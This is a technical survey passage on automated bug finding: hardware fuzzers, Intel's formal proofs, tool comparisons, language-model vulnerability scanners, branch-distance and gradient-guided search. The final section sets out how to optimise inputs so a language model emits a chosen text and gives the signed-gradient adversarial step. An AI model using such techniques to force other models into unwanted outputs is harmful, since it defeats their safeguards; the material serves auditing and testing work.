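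Fuzzers also need a way to recognise a bug, because a faulty processor usually keeps running with wrong values instead of crashing. DifuzzRTL and TheHuzz run each test program on both the RTL design and a reference model, a simpler simulator that only calculates what each instruction should do. If the results differ, either the processor has a bug or the standard allows both results, so a person has to check. The reference model leaves out internal mechanisms such as branch prediction, so the comparison can miss flaws in them.

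Cascade (2024) builds long, valid programs at random, without using coverage, and uses a simulator to work out the values they should produce. The programs use these values to decide where to jump, so a wrong result tends to make the processor jump to the wrong place and keep the program from finishing. Cascade therefore doesn't need to compare every step. *SimFuzz* (2026) argues that coverage-guided processor fuzzers generate many redundant tests.

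These tools have found real bugs in open-source processors. TheHuzz found that CVA6, a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, executed some illegal instructions and incorrectly decoded FENCE.I, an instruction programs use after changing their own code. TheHuzz needed about 13,600 tests to find the FENCE.I bug and 1.81 million to find the illegal-instruction bug. Murali and colleagues note that the processors in these studies are small compared with commercial ones.

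### Giving the hard cases to a solver

HyPFuzz, from 2023, combines TheHuzz's approach with a formal verification tool, much as Driller combines AFL with a concolic engine. The formal tool searches for inputs that reach regions the fuzzer has not covered, and the fuzzer then mutates those inputs. HyPFuzz needed 143,000 tests to find the illegal-instruction bug, about a thirteenth as many as TheHuzz. It also found three bugs that TheHuzz had not reported, but needed slightly more tests than TheHuzz to find a bug in how cached data is handled. Murali and colleagues warn that the method relies on assertions from the designers, who may overlook the same corner cases as other people.

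However, test counts from different studies are weak evidence of which fuzzer is best. When the developers of two later fuzzers ran TheHuzz, it found the illegal-instruction bug after 93 tests in one study and 1,480 in the other. The difference between 93 and 1.81 million is far larger than any improvement HyPFuzz achieved.

A newer hybrid, TargetFuzz (2025), uses a SAT solver to generate starting inputs for a chosen part of the design and then fuzzes from those inputs. This suits problems where a few exact values lead to a region with many possible behaviours.

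### AI-assisted hardware fuzzing

Random changes to a processor's test program often produce invalid instructions, or programs that stop before doing anything interesting. Singh and colleagues describe three tools that train a neural network to write better programs. The first, HFL (2025), chooses the parts of each instruction separately and receives a reward when its programs increase coverage. It achieved higher coverage than earlier fuzzers with less than 1% as many tests.

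GenHuzz (2025) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, so its choice of the next instruction can depend on more of the earlier program. Its reward also depends on whether programs are valid and varied, because a generator rewarded only for coverage tends to repeat a few successful patterns. GenHuzz found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in open RISC-V processors, some of which required a carefully coordinated sequence of instructions.

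Because simulation is slow, GoldenFuzz (2026) first trains its generator on the fast reference model, where it can learn to write valid programs, and then moves to the RTL design. It found five new vulnerabilities in open processors and two in a commercial one, using test programs of fewer than 30 instructions.

Singh and colleagues developed these tools themselves, but the vulnerabilities are better evidence than the coverage figures because an engineer can reproduce each one. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) describes another team's fuzzer, ChipFuzzer, which uses a language model to compare code that tests have reached with similar code that they have not. It also uses records of past bugs to choose where to look. It achieved better coverage and bug detection than other fuzzers on three open processors.

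Industry already commonly uses AI, though mostly for separate tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 participants reported using AI beyond trials, but only 9% said it was broadly integrated into their verification work. The main uses were debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage.

### Replacing simulation with proof at Intel

Intel used proof instead of testing to verify a large component of the Core i7, the execution cluster. This component does the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions (the small operations into which a processor breaks its instructions). An instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input pairs, far too many to test.

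Kaivola and colleagues used symbolic simulation, the circuit counterpart of symbolic execution. Each signal holds a formula, stored as a decision diagram, that gives its value for every possible input. For each microinstruction, they checked that the circuit's result matched a written specification whenever certain conditions held. Most checks were fairly direct, but those for multiplication and division had to be split into smaller steps, as one would expect given how large decision diagrams for multiplication get.

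The engineers wrote an inductive invariant with about 800 parts to prove that the control logic guaranteed those conditions. Some conditions also depended on the rest of the processor. The team turned these into automatic checks and ran them during full-chip simulation, which exposed many wrong assumptions.

The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people at a time, which was similar to or slightly larger than a typical testing team for such a component. Intel still used simulation early in the project but dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster. Full-chip testing found two more that the proofs had missed. Three of the five bugs came from incorrect specifications, and two were in logic that the team had not yet finished verifying.

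The team argues that proving only part of a component saves little testing. Engineers rely on varied tests to reach situations they forgot to list, so they would still have to run tests through the proved part. Replacing simulation altogether worked here because the cluster was fairly self-contained and Intel had methods and code from earlier projects. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* reports that by 2021, comprehensive formal verification of execution engines had become standard in virtually all of Intel's Core projects.

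## Measured comparisons on software error lines

The three guards show what defeats each method, but not how often such obstacles occur in ordinary programs. Measuring that requires running many tools on the same programs under the same limits. Beyer and Lemberger did this with ten tools in 2017, and a yearly competition now makes such comparisons. Google and Anthropic have also published comparisons for language models, which look for bugs by reading the code.

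### Ten tools on 1,490 faulty programs

The programs came from the SV-Benchmarks collection, and each had a known bug that could lead to a call to an error function. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. Six of the tools generate tests, and Beyer and Lemberger counted a bug as found only if running the program on those tests reached the error line. The other four were the model checkers that had done best at finding bugs in that year's verification competition. For them, a bug counted if the tool reported it with a witness, a description of the path to the error.

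| Tool | Method | Found in all 1,490 programs | Found in the 1,115 that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRTest | Random testing | 292 | 292 |
| Crest-ppc | Concolic testing | 376 | 376 |
| AFL | Coverage-guided fuzzing | 605 | 605 |
| KLEE | Symbolic execution | 826 | 826 |
| CBMC | Bounded model checking | 830 | 779 |
| CPA-Seq | Several kinds of model checking in turn | 889 | 819 |
| ESBMC-incr | Bounded model checking with a rising bound | 949 | 830 |
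| All ten tools together | | 1,176 | 1,014 |

Beyer and Lemberger concluded that model checkers find more bugs than testers, and in less time. The best model checker in their comparison found 15% more bugs than KLEE, the best tester. Random testing found a fifth of the bugs, so finding many of them hardly required a search method.

Most of that lead comes from programs that a tester can't run. The collection included 375 programs that don't compile, mostly Linux device drivers with some of the surrounding code missing. A model checker can assume that a missing function may return any value, but a tester has to execute the program. On the 1,115 programs that compile, the model checkers lead by only 830 to 826.

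The ranking also depends on how bugs are counted. If a bug counts only when a second tool confirms the witness, ESBMC-incr drops from 949 to 705 and CPA-Seq takes the lead with 857. KLEE, with 826, then ranks above the three remaining model checkers. This count is a little unfair to them, because the confirming tools sometimes fail to confirm a correct witness.

The two groups also had different goals. The testers mostly try to cover as many branches as they can, while the model checkers looked only for the error line. This may matter a lot, because two testers found far fewer bugs than model checkers that use the same engines. FShell relies on CBMC and found 236 bugs, compared with 830 for CBMC. CPATiger shares its code base with CPA-Seq and found 57, compared with 889. Both gaps are larger than any gap between the best tools of different methods.

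The evidence on speed is mixed. For the bugs they found, ESBMC-incr took a median of 1.9 seconds and KLEE took 3.6, but on average ESBMC-incr took 61 seconds and KLEE 33. Neither the model checkers nor the testers raised many false alarms. On 4,203 programs without a known bug, no model checker reported more than six. The testers reported three, which Beyer and Lemberger traced to mistakes in the benchmark.

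### How the kind of program changes the order

The totals hide large differences between categories.

| Category | Programs | Random testing | AFL | KLEE | Best model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrays | 81 | 25 | 26 | 22 | 6 |
| Loops | 46 | 33 | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 31 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 31 |
| Sequentialised threads | 170 | 3 | 4 | 123 | 135 |
| Device drivers | 307 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 113 |

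The ranking reverses for arrays and loops, where AFL found the most bugs. On arrays, even random testing found four times as many bugs as the best model checker, probably because running a loop over a long array takes microseconds, while a bounded model checker's formula grows with every iteration.

AFL found almost nothing in the sequentialised programs, which imitate several threads within a single one. Triggering an error in such a program may require a particular series of steps, and coverage probably provides little indication that the first part of the series is right. KLEE did badly on floating-point programs because it replaced floating-point unknowns with concrete values.

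A tool's total therefore depends on how many programs of each kind the collection contains. Beyer and Lemberger also warn that the model checkers' developers may have tuned their tools to this collection. All four model checkers had competed on it before, but only one of the testers had. The time limit may also have favoured solvers, since the fuzzing experiments described earlier often ran for 24 hours.

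A combination of tools found more bugs than the best single tool. The programs that compile contained 84 bugs that only testing tools found and 127 that only model checkers found.

### The 2026 testing competition

In the Cover-Error category of the Test-Comp competition, every tool is given the same goal, which is to generate a test that makes the program call `reach_error`. A tool gets a point only if the call happens when the organisers run the program on one of its tests. All the programs contain a reachable error, so no tool gets credit for proving that the error is unreachable. *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing* (Beyer, 2026) reports the latest results, on 1,895 programs with the same limits on processor time and memory as in 2017.

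| Tool | Method | Errors reached | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuSeBMC | Fuzzing and bounded model checking | 1,486 (78%) | 1 |
| KLEEF | Symbolic execution, derived from KLEE | 1,413 (75%) | Unranked |
| KLEE | Symbolic execution | 1,213 (64%) | Unranked |
| Symbiotic | Slicing and symbolic execution | 1,151 (61%) | 2 |
| Fizzer | Fuzzing guided by numerical slopes | 1,123 (59%) | 3 |
| AFL-to-TC | Fuzzing with AFL | 1,082 (57%) | Not in the top three |
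| ESBMC-kind | Bounded model checking and k-induction | 472 (25%) | Not in the top three |
| PRTest | Random testing | 331 (17%) | Not in the top three |

FuSeBMC works much like Driller, with a bounded model checker in place of the concolic engine. Symbiotic first deletes code that can't affect whether a run reaches the error line, which is called slicing, then runs an engine derived from KLEE on the rest. Fizzer changes the input slightly, measures how the numbers in a comparison change, and adjusts the input in the direction that brings an untried branch closer. It has no constraint solver.

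Fizzer reached only 28 fewer errors than Symbiotic, although Fizzer's developers tick one of the 14 techniques on the organisers' list and Symbiotic's developers tick ten.

Only tools with an active team receive an official place. The older entries KLEEF, KLEE and an earlier variant of FuSeBMC have no active team but scored higher than Symbiotic, so the official second and third places are a poor guide to the best available tools.

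ESBMC's results are the most surprising. One version led the 2017 study, and in the main reachability category of the 2026 verification competition, ESBMC-kind gave more correct answers than the winner. In Test-Comp, however, ESBMC reached only a quarter of the errors. The engine is unlikely to be the main problem, because FuSeBMC uses it too. Test-Comp requires an input that reaches the error when the program runs, whereas a verification competition accepts a description of the path, and converting that description into a working input can fail. The programs also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop each cause explains.

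Over a third of the programs, 658, were new tasks from Intel's TDX Module, security-critical firmware that isolates virtual machines from the rest of a computer. A tool that solved none of them could have scored at most 1,237, so FuSeBMC must have solved at least 249. FuSeBMC led Symbiotic by 335, so these tasks alone could have determined the size of the lead or even which of the two ranked higher.

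### Language models that read the code

The classical methods work from what a program does. A language model can also work from what the program is supposed to do, which it infers from names, comments, documentation and similar code elsewhere. When the model is an agent, meaning it can run commands and react to the results, it reads the source, picks a suspicious place, writes an input that should trigger the fault and runs the program on it.

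An agent can solve guards A and B just by reading them, but guard C stops it as it stops every other method.

Language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Newer models may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in their training data, so results on code still in use are more convincing.

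One such result comes from radare2, which analyses compiled programs and has over a million lines of code. In *Myths in R2Land*, its maintainer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, each with an input that reproduced the fault. None was a false alarm. The maintainer had fuzzed the code for years, and earlier in 2026 had fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI system found.

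The scanner checks its findings before it sends them, so we can't tell from this success how often the model is wrong at first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos models. It adds that language models do best on code like their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and may do worse on medical devices or industrial control systems.

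Checking can also take longer than searching. In six months, Anthropic collected more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and people reviewed about 6,000 of them. An input that triggers the fault speeds up checking, but someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is a security problem and how to fix it.

### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on Chrome's JavaScript engine

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, is the best direct comparison between agents and fuzzing. It compares two systems that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing new code within hours. Big Sleep, a language model agent, reviews each day's code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their reports through the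 same system to the same bug tracker.

The winner for April to September 2026 depends on which reports count:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerabilities include many duplicates, which the reporting system can miss when the same bug causes slightly different crashes. For example, the system filed a report on 11 May and closed it the same day because the test case no longer worked, most likely after a developer fixed the same bug under another report. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that led to at least one fix, leaving out duplicates and intended behaviour.

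The resulting score of 45 to 37 is roughly a tie, as Groß writes. If both systems found bugs at the same average rate, counts this small would often differ by eight or more by chance.

Only 25% of the specific bugs in these reports overlapped. This figure is probably too low because, for example, a developer may fix a bug that one system reported before the other system finds it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. In both cases, many bugs came from only one system, and Groß recommends using both systems.

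A low overlap doesn't by itself show that fuzzers and language models are good at different things. Two searches that each find a random half of the same 100 bugs will have about 25 in common and find about 75 in total, an overlap of a third. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a stronger example with three language models. The security company Echo ran them on the same three open-source projects with the same instructions and checks. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. The three models had only one of these in common, and 100 had come from a single model. Big Sleep and Fuzzilli overlap more than these models did, even though they work in completely different ways.

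The study doesn't establish which system is cheaper. Google has done some work to make its fuzzing infrastructure efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either system for the lowest cost per bug. The result may also not apply to other software, since Fuzzilli is a specialised fuzzer and most programs don't have one.

### Bugs that cause no crash

Fuzzilli and Big Sleep mostly look for faults that cause a crash, but many bugs don't cause one. A compression library might return the wrong data without any invalid memory access, and a fuzzer can then run the input that triggers the bug and discard it. To catch such a bug, someone first has to write the missing error line, for example `if (decompress(compress(x)) != x) reach_error();`. Testers call such a check an oracle.

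Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which it defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. The test used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. Each method had three tries at each bug.

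*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports how many of 21 bugs each method exposed when used with the model Mythos 5. When the researchers told the model which rule the code broke, informal proofs of correctness exposed all 21, code review 20, symbolic execution 13, and fuzzing with checks that the model wrote one. When they didn't tell it the rule, code review exposed 11 and proofs eight.

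Knowing the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found, so recognising the error was a large part of the difficulty. Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, so there were other difficulties too. The model's checks may have been too weak, or the inputs that trigger the bugs too rare. Symbolic execution found 13 bugs, which suggests that rare inputs played a role. Developers had also fuzzed several of these libraries for years, so the bugs that a fuzzer finds easily were probably already gone.

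Without being told the rule, Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Mythos 5.2 found 15. This progress is hard to interpret because the test set is small and newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. The new bugs are better evidence. The proof method exposed more than a hundred errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

One of these errors had been there since 2020. The verifier relied on the rule that a certain pointer is never zero, but applied it to a comparison of only 32 bits. A 64-bit number can be nonzero while its lower 32 bits are all zero, so the verifier accepted a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain more privileges. A fuzzer that checks for crashes would miss this kind of error unless the accepted program then did visible damage.

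Language models can also write formal proofs, which a program can check, unlike these informal ones. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. While doing so, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

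### Separating the method from the benchmark

A difference that comes from the method should appear on different benchmarks, and the way the method works should explain it. The weakness of random testing meets both conditions. Random testing was the weakest approach both times, finding 20% of the errors in 2017 and 17% in 2026, while the best tool found more than three times as many.

Constraint solving also found more errors than coverage feedback in both years. KLEE found 37% more errors than AFL in 2017 and 12% more than AFL-to-TC in 2026. The programs and tool versions had changed, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that fuzzers have caught up.

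Whether KLEE ranks above the model checkers depends on whether the collection includes device drivers and whether a bug needs confirmation. Big Sleep's small lead over Fuzzilli similarly depends on how Groß counted. But the method clearly explains why fuzzing nearly tied on V8 and found only one of the 21 logic bugs, because a fuzzer needs a signal such as a crash to recognise an error.

Combining tools found more bugs in every comparison that measured it, and the winner of Test-Comp is a combination of tools. Running several tools of the same kind would also produce some of that gain, as it did with Echo's three language models.

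## Gradients for ordinary programs

Fizzer took third place in Test-Comp by following numerical slopes in ordinary C programs, so this kind of search can work without a neural network. It requires a number that changes gradually with the input and reaches a known value at the error. The values a guard compares often meet these requirements, although its truth value doesn't.

### Branch distance

Branch distance measures how far an input was from making a condition true. Lakhotia, McMinn and Harman, in *Automated Test Data Generation for Coverage*, trace the idea to Miller and Spooner, who proposed in the 1970s that numerical optimisation could find test inputs. Korel developed it further in 1990. These are common formulas for whole numbers:

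| Condition | Distance while the condition is false |
|---|---|
| a == b | the absolute value of a − b |
| a < b | a − b + 1 |
| p and q | distance of p + distance of q |

The distance is 0 once the condition holds. The extra 1 in the second row keeps it above 0 when a equals b.

In C, `p && q` skips q if p is false, so a tool may have no distance for q. AUSTIN, a search-based testing tool, avoids this by splitting such conditions into nested `if` statements. It counts the conditions around the target that the run never reached, then adds the distance at the branch where the run turned away from the target, scaled to less than 1. An input that gets one condition deeper therefore always scores better than one that only gets closer at an earlier condition.

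For guard A, the distance is |3x + 7 − 1000|. It is 993 at x = 0 and falls by 3 for each unit x moves towards 331. AUSTIN starts at 0, tries a step of 1 in each direction, and doubles its steps in the better direction as long as the distance falls. It would get to 256, overshoot at 512, and start again from 256 with small steps. Reaching 331 takes about 30 runs, compared with 4.3 billion for random guessing.

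Wraparound adds two local minima where the search can get stuck. As x goes through all its 32-bit values, 3x + 7 passes through the full range three times. It equals 1,000 only on the first pass, when x is 331. The closest it gets is 999 on one of the other passes and 1,001 on the other. A random starting point has about a one-in-three chance of leading the search to 331. AUSTIN restarts from random values when it gets stuck, so it would usually need only a few attempts.

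Branch distance also works on some conditions that a solver fails on. For x·y = 6, CUTE could replace x with 4 and find no whole-number solution for y. A search starting from x = 4 and y = 1 has a distance of 2, and raising x to 6 brings it to 0.

### Where the slope disappears

A small rewrite of guard A removes its slope:

```c
ok = (3*x + 7 == 1000);   // ok is 0 or 1
if (ok) reach_error();
```

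At the `if`, the distance is now 1 for every x except 331, so the search can't tell which values are closer to 331. Testers call this the flag problem. A tool can often solve it by measuring the distance where the program computes `ok` instead of at the `if`. That doesn't help if the flag doesn't come from a numerical comparison, such as when the program reads it from a table of yes-or-no entries.

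For guard C, the distance is the difference between hash(y) and K. It can be computed for every input, but it doesn't guide the search, because a near miss doesn't help in choosing the next input.

Guard B has a slope if the tool records the smallest value of |count − 1000| during the run. This is equivalent to scoring runs by their highest count, as suggested for concolic testing. It works only because the program stores its progress in a number that the guard compares with 1000. If the program used 1,001 states with arbitrary labels, the difference between two labels would be unrelated to the number of steps remaining.

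### Search-based and concolic testing on real programs

Lakhotia and colleagues compared AUSTIN with the concolic tool CUTE on four open-source C programs totalling 87,589 lines. Each tool had two minutes per function, and they repeated every test 30 times. On three of the programs, neither tool covered more than half the branches. On the fourth, a scatter-plot program called `plot2d`, AUSTIN covered 77% and CUTE 50%, including branches in called functions. Thirteen functions in `plot2d` contained loops with no fixed limit, and CUTE kept adding iterations instead of trying other branches.

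Lakhotia and colleagues found that AUSTIN generally covered more branches, but slopes were only part of the reason. When CUTE's solver couldn't handle a condition, CUTE abandoned it, while AUSTIN could try up to 10,000 runs on the same branch. With no slope to follow, those runs amounted to a random search. CUTE also couldn't attempt 81 functions, in some cases because its modified version of the code didn't compile.

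AUSTIN did worse when a function had many inputs. One function in `libogg`, a multimedia library, takes a data structure with 18 members, including an array of 282 characters. AUSTIN adjusts one value at a time, and it ran out of time after covering five of the function's eight branches. CUTE covered seven in less than a second. CUTE dates from 2005, so these results are weak evidence of how current solvers would compare.

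### Measuring slopes by running the program

A tool can estimate a gradient with finite differences. It changes one input value slightly, runs the program again, and divides the change in distance by the change in the input. For a large file, this would waste many runs on bytes that have no effect on the branch. Angora, a fuzzer from 2018, finds the relevant bytes by tracking how input data flows through the program, while Fizzer finds them by experiment.

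Jonáš, Strejček and colleagues (2024), in *Gray-Box Fuzzing via Gradient Descent and Boolean Expression Coverage*, describe Fizzer's procedure:

1. Run the program and record the left side minus the right side of every comparison, including those stored in flags.
2. Choose a comparison that has had only one outcome so far. Flip each input bit in turn, and note which bytes change its distance.
3. If another input has already produced the missing outcome for the same comparison elsewhere in the run, try copying its relevant bytes.
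4. If that fails, estimate the slope for each relevant value and jump to where a straight line would reach zero. Also try jumps up to a thousand times longer or shorter, keep the best result, and repeat.

On guard A, the first jump reaches x = 331, as Eclipser's straight line did. Unusually long jumps can also move the search out of a false solution.

Fizzer compares distances only between executions whose earlier comparisons had the same outcomes. On guard B, those outcomes determine every bit and therefore `count`, so the gradient is zero. Fizzer can still use the distance to choose which execution to explore further, but it needs another method to lengthen the run of ones.

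The organiser of Test-Comp ran Fizzer on 2,933 programs from the 2023 competition. It covered 57.3% of branches on average, compared with 61.0% for the winner, FuSeBMC, whose methods include a constraint solver. On sequentialised programs, where an error can depend on a long series of steps, Fizzer covered 66.5% and FuSeBMC 87.8%. On 145 programs, however, Fizzer had the best coverage of the four tools compared, so it is still useful alongside tools that use a solver.

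### Training a neural network to imitate a program

NEUZZ trains a neural network, called a surrogate model, as a smooth approximation of the whole program. The network predicts from an input's bytes which edges, or jumps between blocks of code, the program will take. Each prediction is a number between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the bytes, even where the program's behaviour changes abruptly.

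She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, describe this loop:

1. Run AFL for an hour to collect inputs, about 2,000 on average, and record the edges each one takes.
2. Train the network on these records. Merge edges that always occur together, which reduces the number of predictions from about 65,000 to 4,000.
3. Pick 100 edges and two inputs. For each combination, calculate how strongly each byte affects the network's prediction.
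4. Change the most influential bytes together, in the direction the gradient gives and then in the opposite direction, by every amount from 1 to 255. Repeat with larger groups of bytes.
5. Run the program on the resulting million or so inputs. Keep those that reach new edges, retrain the network, and return to step 3.

NEUZZ uses the gradient to decide which bytes to change and in which direction, but not by how much. On LAVA-M, a set of four small utilities with planted bugs that each require a particular four-byte number, NEUZZ triggered 1,719 bugs, Angora 1,675, and AFL with split comparisons 132. The network's gradient only located the first important byte. Because the team had already split the four-byte comparisons into single-byte ones, NEUZZ could then try all 256 values of each of the four bytes in turn, or 1,024 tries per bug.

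In 24-hour tests on ten ordinary programs, She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ found about three times as many new edges as other fuzzers. On `readelf`, which displays the structure of compiled programs, NEUZZ found 4,942 new edges and AFL found 746. On the small compression library `zlib`, NEUZZ found 376 and AFL found 374. Across the ten programs, NEUZZ found 60 bugs and AFL found 29.

### Independent tests of NEUZZ

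*Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported much smaller gains after running NEUZZ's code on 28 programs, five times each. NEUZZ found 10.5% more edges than AFL on average, but the difference ranged from 31.2% fewer to 180.5% more, with the best results mostly on larger programs. When edges were counted as in the original study, NEUZZ's lead grew to 35.3%, still far below a factor of three.

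Wu and colleagues also reversed the ranking so that NEUZZ focused on the bytes with the smallest gradients. Its average fell from 22,395 new edges to 20,724, close to AFL's 20,265. The gradients therefore contain useful information, although the reversed version did better on five programs. Adding AFL-style random changes and choosing edges more carefully raised coverage by 43.1%, much more than the gradients had.

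The benefit is modest, probably because the network can't learn what leads to an edge that none of its training inputs took. It can only identify bytes that influence known edges, and changing those bytes may send the program down a neighbouring branch. NEUZZ's network predicted about 95% of outcomes correctly, but such figures can be misleading when edges are rarely taken. If one input in a hundred takes an edge, a model that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time.

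Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours each, and AFL did better than NEUZZ on 20 of them. They also built an improved version, Neuzz++, but standard fuzzers almost always beat it too.

NEUZZ's developers dispute this in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024). They attribute the result to errors in the test platform, including an initialisation bug, a crash, and mistakes in collecting the training data and results. They report that NEUZZ outperformed AFL after they corrected these errors, but they tested only four programs, with five runs each, and compared NEUZZ only with AFL.

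If the alleged errors are real, the 20-to-3 result isn't a fair measure of NEUZZ. But they can't be why the 2022 study found modest gains, because that study was done before the disputed platform existed. An advantage of about 10% over AFL, varying widely between programs, is more plausible than the threefold advantage originally reported. An advantage that small is little reason to use NEUZZ today, since AFL is no longer the strongest fuzzer.

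### Surrogates for circuits and difficult code

A surrogate is more attractive when each test is slow, as in chip simulation, where an engineer may wait overnight for results. In *Learning Semantic Representations to Verify Hardware Designs*, Vasudevan, Jiang and colleagues trained a network called Design2Vec to predict whether a test will reach a given branch of a circuit. Its inputs include a graph of the RTL code, so it can make predictions for branches that were not in its training data. On Google's TPU, a chip for machine learning, these predictions were about 91% accurate, compared with at most 43% for a network that wasn't given the code.

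Design2Vec starts from a random test and adjusts the test's parameters in the direction that raises the predicted chance of reaching a chosen branch. These parameters control how the simulation generates random signals, which can create a gradient that the circuit itself lacks. The simulator then runs the most promising tests.

Suppose the parameter for guard B is p, the chance that each bit is 1. The average wait for 1,000 ones in a row is (p⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1)/(1 − p) cycles. Raising p from 0.99 to the earlier example's 0.999 cuts this from about 2.3 million cycles to 1,720, so gradient search has a slope to follow. But at p = 0.5, a surrogate would have no successful runs to learn that slope from.

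Design2Vec needed 17, 2 and 17 simulations to reach three TPU branches that random tests almost never covered, while Google's general-purpose optimiser Vizier needed 22, 90 and 78. The comparison favours Design2Vec because it aimed at one branch at a time, while Vizier tried to maximise total coverage. On IBEX, an open-source processor, both tools failed on most of the 22 hardest branches.

Symbolic execution can also use a surrogate for only the part of a program that it can't analyse. *Neuro-Symbolic Execution*, by Shen, Shinde and colleagues, describes NeuEx, an extension of KLEE that trains a network on sample runs of that part. NeuEx turns the remaining path conditions into a distance and uses gradients to look for an input that satisfies both those conditions and the network's approximation of the code. In one example, an audio library divides by the loudest value in a file, so it fails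 if that value is 0. KLEE got stuck in earlier loops that read the file. Across seven programs, NeuEx found 33 bugs in 12 hours, while KLEE alone found 17.

### When a program has a slope, and what it costs

Gradients are useful where a function is smooth. Neural networks are smooth by design, but ordinary programs are smooth only in places. A program has a usable slope when the error depends on a number that the tool can observe, and small changes to the input change that number steadily without first making the program take another path. Guard A meets these conditions over long stretches, and guard C never does. Guard B meets them only with a measure that can compare runs on different paths.

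Even where a slope exists, estimating it takes extra runs. For a 10,000-byte file, changing each byte once takes 10,000 runs, or about a second for a program that runs 10,000 times per second. Fizzer's bit-by-bit check would take eight seconds at that speed. Once the tool has found that only four bytes matter, each new estimate takes four extra runs. But if each run takes a night, checking ten parameters one after another would take ten nights.

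A surrogate can calculate the slope for all 10,000 bytes at once. However, NEUZZ first needs an hour of fuzzing and up to two minutes of training on a graphics processor, and the resulting gradient may still point in the wrong direction. When the system under test is itself a neural network, backpropagation gives the exact gradient for every input value without a surrogate.

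## Gradient search for inputs to a neural network

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a number, so a tester first has to express the bad state as a number. Branch distance does this for ordinary programs. For a network, the natural choice is often a difference between output scores.

### Turning a bad state into a number

The margin m(x) = s_dog(x) − s_cat(x) measures how close an input x is to satisfying the guard "the score for 'dog' exceeds the score for 'cat'". The network makes the error when m is above 0, and a margin of −0.3 is closer to the error than one of −5. If any wrong category counts as an error, m is the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score for the right one.

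*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) gives each condition a loss that is 0 when the condition holds. The loss for "p and q" is the sum of the losses for p and q, as in branch distance. The loss for "p or q" is their product, which is 0 when either loss is 0.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the bad state is that the model answers prompt x with a particular text o. Whether the answer equals o is a yes-or-no question with no slope, like the flag in the rewritten guard A. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, an early study of this kind, therefore maximise the logarithm of the text's probability:

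log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + … + log p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

If p(o | x) is above one half, a model that always picks the most likely token must produce o. The probability of o is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token must have a probability above one half, and no other token can be more likely.

### What the gradient costs

The small network from the first section computes h = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and s = W₂h + b₂. Let c be a list with 1 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, so that the margin is c · s. Its gradient is

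∇m = W₁ᵀ D W₂ᵀ c

where D sets to zero every entry that max(0, ·) had switched off, and ᵀ means that the table's rows and columns swap places. Backpropagation works from right to left. W₂ᵀc gives the effect of each hidden value on the margin, D removes the inactive ones, and W₁ᵀ converts the rest into effects of the inputs. Each multiplication uses a table from the forward run and takes about as much work as it did there.

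A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. In a network with 1,000 hidden values and 10 categories, one forward run takes about 3.1 million multiplications, and the backward calculation takes about as many. Finite differences would need 3,073 forward runs, one for the original picture and one for each changed input, or about 9.5 billion multiplications. That is roughly 1,500 times as much work as one forward run and one backward calculation together.

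For d inputs, finite differences need d + 1 runs, while backpropagation needs a small constant multiple of the computation for one run, however large d is. Backpropagation uses more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward run until the backward calculation has used them.

### The signed-gradient step and projected gradient descent

Suppose a tester may change each input by at most ε. A small change δ moves the margin by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient. Each term is largest when δᵢ uses the whole budget in the direction of gᵢ's sign, which gives the signed-gradient step:

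x′ = x + ε · sign(∇m(x))

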